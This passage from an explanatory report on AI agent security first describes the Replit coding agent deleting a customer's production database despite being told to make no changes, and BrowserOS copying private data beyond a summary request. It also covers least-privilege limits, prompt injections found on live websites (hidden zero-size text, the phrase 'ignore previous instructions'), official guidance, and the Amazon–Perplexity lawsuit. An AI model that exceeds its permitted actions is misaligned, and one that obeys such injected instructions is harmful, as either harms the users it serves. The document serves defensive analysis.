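| None: the full session | 25,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The document site only | 5,000 | Impossible | Succeeds |
| A token to read this document | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| The same token and a check on each call | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

The site limit stops the email but may not keep the prices secret, because the agent can share the folder with an outsider without leaving the document site. Making the site read-only for the agent would prevent both the sharing and the deletion, but the agent could still read 4,999 files it does not need. An ordinary files.read scope has the same problem. Only a token limited to the document the agent needs would remove all the excess access.

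Now suppose the employee also asks the agent to compare the supplier's offer with 12 rival quotes, email the comparison to the purchasing team and send the supplier a confirmation of receipt. The task requires access to 13 files and permission to send email.

| Limit on the agent | Items it can read | Prices sent to a stranger | Folder deleted | Prices sent to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
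| None: the full session | 25,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The document and mail sites | 25,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A token to read the 13 files and send mail | 13 | Succeeds | Impossible | Succeeds |
| The same token and a check on each recipient | 13 | Impossible | Impossible | Succeeds |

The site limit no longer helps because the task requires both sites. The token prevents the deletion, and the check on recipients stops the message to a stranger. But the supplier can rewrite the hidden instruction to make the agent include the rivals' prices in the confirmation. The prices then leak even though the agent has no excess authority, since it reads only files it needs, uses a tool it needs and writes to an approved recipient.

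A rule about the data could stop this leak. FIDES, for example, could mark the rival quotes as unreadable by the supplier and block any message that contained them. The company could also limit the agent to sending the supplier one fixed confirmation.

Neither remedy protects the comparison. The supplier could falsely write that a rival has withdrawn its offer, and the purchasing team would receive that claim in an approved message. The software cannot exclude the supplier's influence, because the team wants the comparison to depend on the supplier's document. Meng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in ceLLMate, which does not examine the text of comments once a policy allows an agent to post them on GitLab issues.

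### Who writes the rules

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a language model, even indirectly, because an attacker who can influence the model could then expand the agent's rights. El Helou's and Meng's systems both break this rule by having a model choose the permissions. Their defence is that the model works mainly from the user's request and never reads the attacker's web page or email. That prevents most direct manipulation, but the model can still make ordinary mistakes.

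The better choice depends on how predictable the work is. A company that builds an agent to issue refunds knows which tools the agent needs and can set a ceiling by hand. But the company has to keep its list of approved accounts up to date, and a genuine new supplier won't be paid until someone adds its account. Nobody can prepare such a list for a personal assistant that receives a different request every hour, so a model or the user has to choose what the assistant may do.

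Website owners know their own sites best and have good reason to protect customers from theft, but their interests do not always match the user's. A shop, for example, gains little from a policy that helps an agent spend less. Company administrators could write stricter policies for staff but would have to revise them whenever a site changed.

Users also have to be more specific. ceLLMate rejects a request to buy a coffee maker if the user does not name a shop, because it cannot determine which sites the agent should reach. A user who wanted the agent to find the shop loses that option.

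The Model Context Protocol's guidance is to start with minimal scopes and request more when the agent needs them. Getting the first set right then matters less, but each further request needs a decision, and frequent prompts bring back approval fatigue. The agent may also have read an attacker's text by the time it asks for more authority, and that text may have caused the request.

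## Attacks seen in use, official advice and the legal limits of delegation

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts. The largest confirmed thefts, from Nx's users and Salesloft Drift's customers, relied on malware or stolen tokens and did not require deceiving a model. The Cline incident comes closest to a real injection with consequences, because an agent seems to have followed instructions in a stranger's issue title. In 2026, several companies searched the web for instructions aimed at agents to find further attempts.

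### Injected instructions on live websites

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes thirteen cases from the company's monitoring of websites. The most elaborate was a scam page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its owner had hidden 24 injections in the page to get AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. Some were in zero-size text, some repeated the instruction in several languages, and a script assembled others only after the page had loaded.

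Other sites tried to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes or subscribe its user to a paid plan. A spa's website asked for favourable reviews only, and a job seeker's page told AI recruiters to rate the candidate as extremely qualified. One blogger included an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

Among the injections that Unit 42 found, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past AI moderation (9.5 percent). These figures do not show how common injections are on the web. Unit 42 rated the severity of each case by what the attacker intended, because it could rarely see which techniques worked. A hidden line telling agents to delete their database therefore counts as critical even if no agent obeyed it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which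 an attack like the one on the glasses page fooled a working ad checker.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month. It first used software to find pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. It then used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place in the document, and people checked the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches were articles about prompt injection.

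Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude and did not use the methods that researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these unlikely to succeed.

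Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives the rise only as a percentage, so the number of pages could have gone from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now carry out harmful actions more reliably and attackers can automate their work.

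A third search, described in Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, also started from typical phrases. The security company verified ten injections, including some meant to commit financial fraud or steal API keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the searches by Google and Forcepoint found no sophisticated coordinated campaign, though shared templates suggest that some of the people writing the injections use the same tools.

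These results show that strangers write instructions for agents and that some of them want money or data, but neither Unit 42 nor Google reports an agent that carried out a harmful instruction. Unit 42's description of injection as "actively weaponized" goes further than these results support, and its parent company sells products that detect injection.

### What a web search misses

Searching for typical phrases catches careless attackers more easily than careful ones. The email in EchoLeak never mentioned AI, and the notes in Hossen's consent experiment sounded like part of the user's work. A search for a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" would have missed both. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and stores mostly static pages, so Google could have missed an injection that a script assembles in the browser, as on the glasses page.

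Many of the demonstrated attacks arrived in emails, calendar invitations, support tickets and shared documents rather than on public web pages. Outsiders cannot search those sources. The companies that run mail services and agents could look for injections there, but a count of injections on public web pages is weak evidence of what they would find.

### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

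An attack becomes a public report only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the agent and publishes the finding. Data theft can go unnoticed because the original data stays in place. Tracing it to the agent can be difficult because the log may list only the employee, and with ShadowLeak the data left from OpenAI's servers, which the employer's own monitoring doesn't cover. A company that works out what happened may have reasons not to disclose it.

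Suppose that each successful attack has a probability *d* of leading to a public report, independently of the others. The chance that *N* successful attacks produce no report at all is

(1 − *d*)*ᴺ*

If *d*, the chance that a successful attack leads to a report, is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that a hundred successful attacks would produce no reports. With about 300 attacks, that chance falls to 5 percent. If *d* is 50 percent, five attacks are enough to bring it below 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that when harm is more visible, a lack of reports is stronger evidence that few attacks have succeeded.

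People would soon complain about a message sent to every contact in someone's WhatsApp account, and an owner would notice an empty bank account. The lack of such reports is therefore fairly good evidence that attackers have not used agents for conspicuous theft or spam on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that they have not used agents to copy one contract or a few months of mail, because the owner is less likely to notice.

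Attackers may also have easier options, such as stealing tokens from a supplier like Salesloft. While those options exist, the small number of reported injection attacks may reflect attackers' preferences rather than agents' ability to resist injection.

An agent with excess authority can also cause harm when nobody attacks it. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. The browser BrowserOS copied private data between two sites when a user had only asked for a summary. Both agents held rights that their tasks did not require, and narrower rights would have prevented the damage whatever the cause.

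### Advice from governments and OWASP

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Its article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting Hardy's term. Organisations should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, design systems to limit the consequences, and avoid using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

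The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in the same month. The first three entries are agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. OWASP supplements the principle of least privilege with one of least agency, under which developers should give an agent no more independence than its task justifies. An agent that drafts a refund for an employee to send has less agency than one that sends it, even if both can read the same records.

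The list helps developers check for types of attack they have overlooked. It is less useful for finding causes, because one attack can fit several entries. In ForcedLeak, for example, a stranger's text changed the agent's goal, and the agent then misused a legitimate ability to display images.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access. The US standards institute, NIST, was at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how organisations should identify and authorise them.

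All of this advice is based on the premise that injection remains a risk after training and filtering, and relies on limits to the agent's authority to contain it. This is consistent with the experimental evidence, but a company applying least privilege must still work out which rights a task needs. In experiments by El Helou and colleagues, a language model often chose the wrong tools for tasks that needed several. General guidance is therefore easier to follow for an agent with one fixed job than for a personal assistant.

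### Whether companies should block AI browsers

The advisory company Gartner gave much blunter advice in *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* (December 2025), telling security managers to block these browsers for the foreseeable future. Besides injection, it was concerned that the browsers send page contents, history and open tabs to the vendor's servers, and that their default settings put convenience ahead of security. It also foresaw employees using an agent to complete their compulsory security training.

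The later attacks on Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome strengthened Gartner's case, as did some vendors' refusal to accept the researchers' reports. A company that blocks the browser immediately removes the agent's access to employees' accounts, even if it does not understand the attacks. It can lift the block later, but it cannot recover leaked data.

Critics of blocking reply that some employees will use the tools anyway, perhaps by installing an unapproved browser or by forwarding work documents to a private account and using an agent there. The company then has no contract with the vendor, no control over the settings and no logs. An approved agent with restrictions could be safer than a ban that many people ignore.

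Whether it would be depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of employees who would use an approved agent, *b* the share who would use an unapproved one despite a ban, and *k* the risk from an unapproved user relative to an approved one. If nobody uses an unapproved agent when an approved one is available, a ban reduces the total risk when

*bk* < *a*

Suppose 40 percent of employees would use an approved agent and 10 percent would use one despite a ban. The ban then reduces the risk unless unapproved use is at least four times as dangerous as approved use. It could well be that dangerous if the approved agent works signed out on a remote computer and the unapproved one runs in the employee's normal browser. A ban also loses the value of the work the agent would have done, which this calculation leaves out.

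A ban on named products also doesn't cover the agents built into Chrome and Edge, browsers that companies already use, so an administrator has to turn off the feature as well as block installations. A practical policy for most companies would be to block agents in employees' signed-in browsers and offer a signed-out or remote one for public research. Employees with ordinary research tasks would then have less reason to evade the block. Those who want an agent to answer their mail would still be dissatisfied, and the company would have to accept some risk if it allowed this or some resentment if it refused.

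### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

An employer can tell its staff not to use an agent, but it is less clear whether a website can block agents acting for customers who themselves have permission to use the site. Amazon has been litigating this question against Perplexity since November 2025.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and it repeated this after the launch. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity did not use a string that would have revealed the agent and allowed Amazon to block it. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, Amazon claimed that Perplexity deliberately made Comet's activity look as though it came from Google Chrome.

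Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. For its claim under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorization or beyond it,
3. thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer, which includes practically any computer used in interstate commerce, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

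Amazon argued that the agent's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers decide what the agent does on each page. Perplexity replied that its computers never contact Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer loads the page, the agent sends screenshots of it to Perplexity, and Perplexity's servers send back instructions. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. It also argued that Amazon was trying to block its own customers so that it could keep showing them advertisements.

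In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, though she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered Perplexity to keep it out. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

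On 4 August the appeals court set the order aside. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to prove even the first element. He reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and that the agent is only a tool, so the user accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not.

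The judges did not find a close precedent. In an earlier case, Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, and the same court held the company liable. But the court assumed in that case that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook, and mainly discussed whether that access was authorized. In another case, a lower court declined to extend liability to a browser extension that passively recorded data Facebook had already sent to its users. Comet's agent does more than that, because it moves around the site.

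Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They were concerned that a broad reading could make ordinary users criminally liable. They limited the decision to the facts of the case and acknowledged that the law would change as the technology develops.

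The decision rests on who gained access, so it does not settle whether a customer's permission is enough when the website refuses permission. The court treated the agent as part of the user rather than as a separate party that needs Amazon's consent, which resembles how agents already appear in most access logs. The decision also leaves open who must pay if an attacker takes over the agent and it places an order the user never wanted.

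On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling (Yona, 2026). Amazon complained that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that companies no longer knew when they were responsible for what their agents do (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). The court denied Amazon's request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

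Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on Comet contacting Amazon from the user's own computer, so a product that works through Perplexity's servers could lead to a different result. The case has not gone to trial.

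On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, without waiting for a court ruling. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon told customers in a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. It objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

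Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves has merit as a security measure, whatever the company's commercial motives. A shop that knows an agent is using a session can require the customer to confirm an order on their phone before accepting it, and record that the agent placed it. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which Perplexity and Meta have reason to fear. If websites use identification mainly to exclude competitors' agents, vendors will keep disguising their agents as ordinary browsers, and websites will be unable to apply stricter checks to them.
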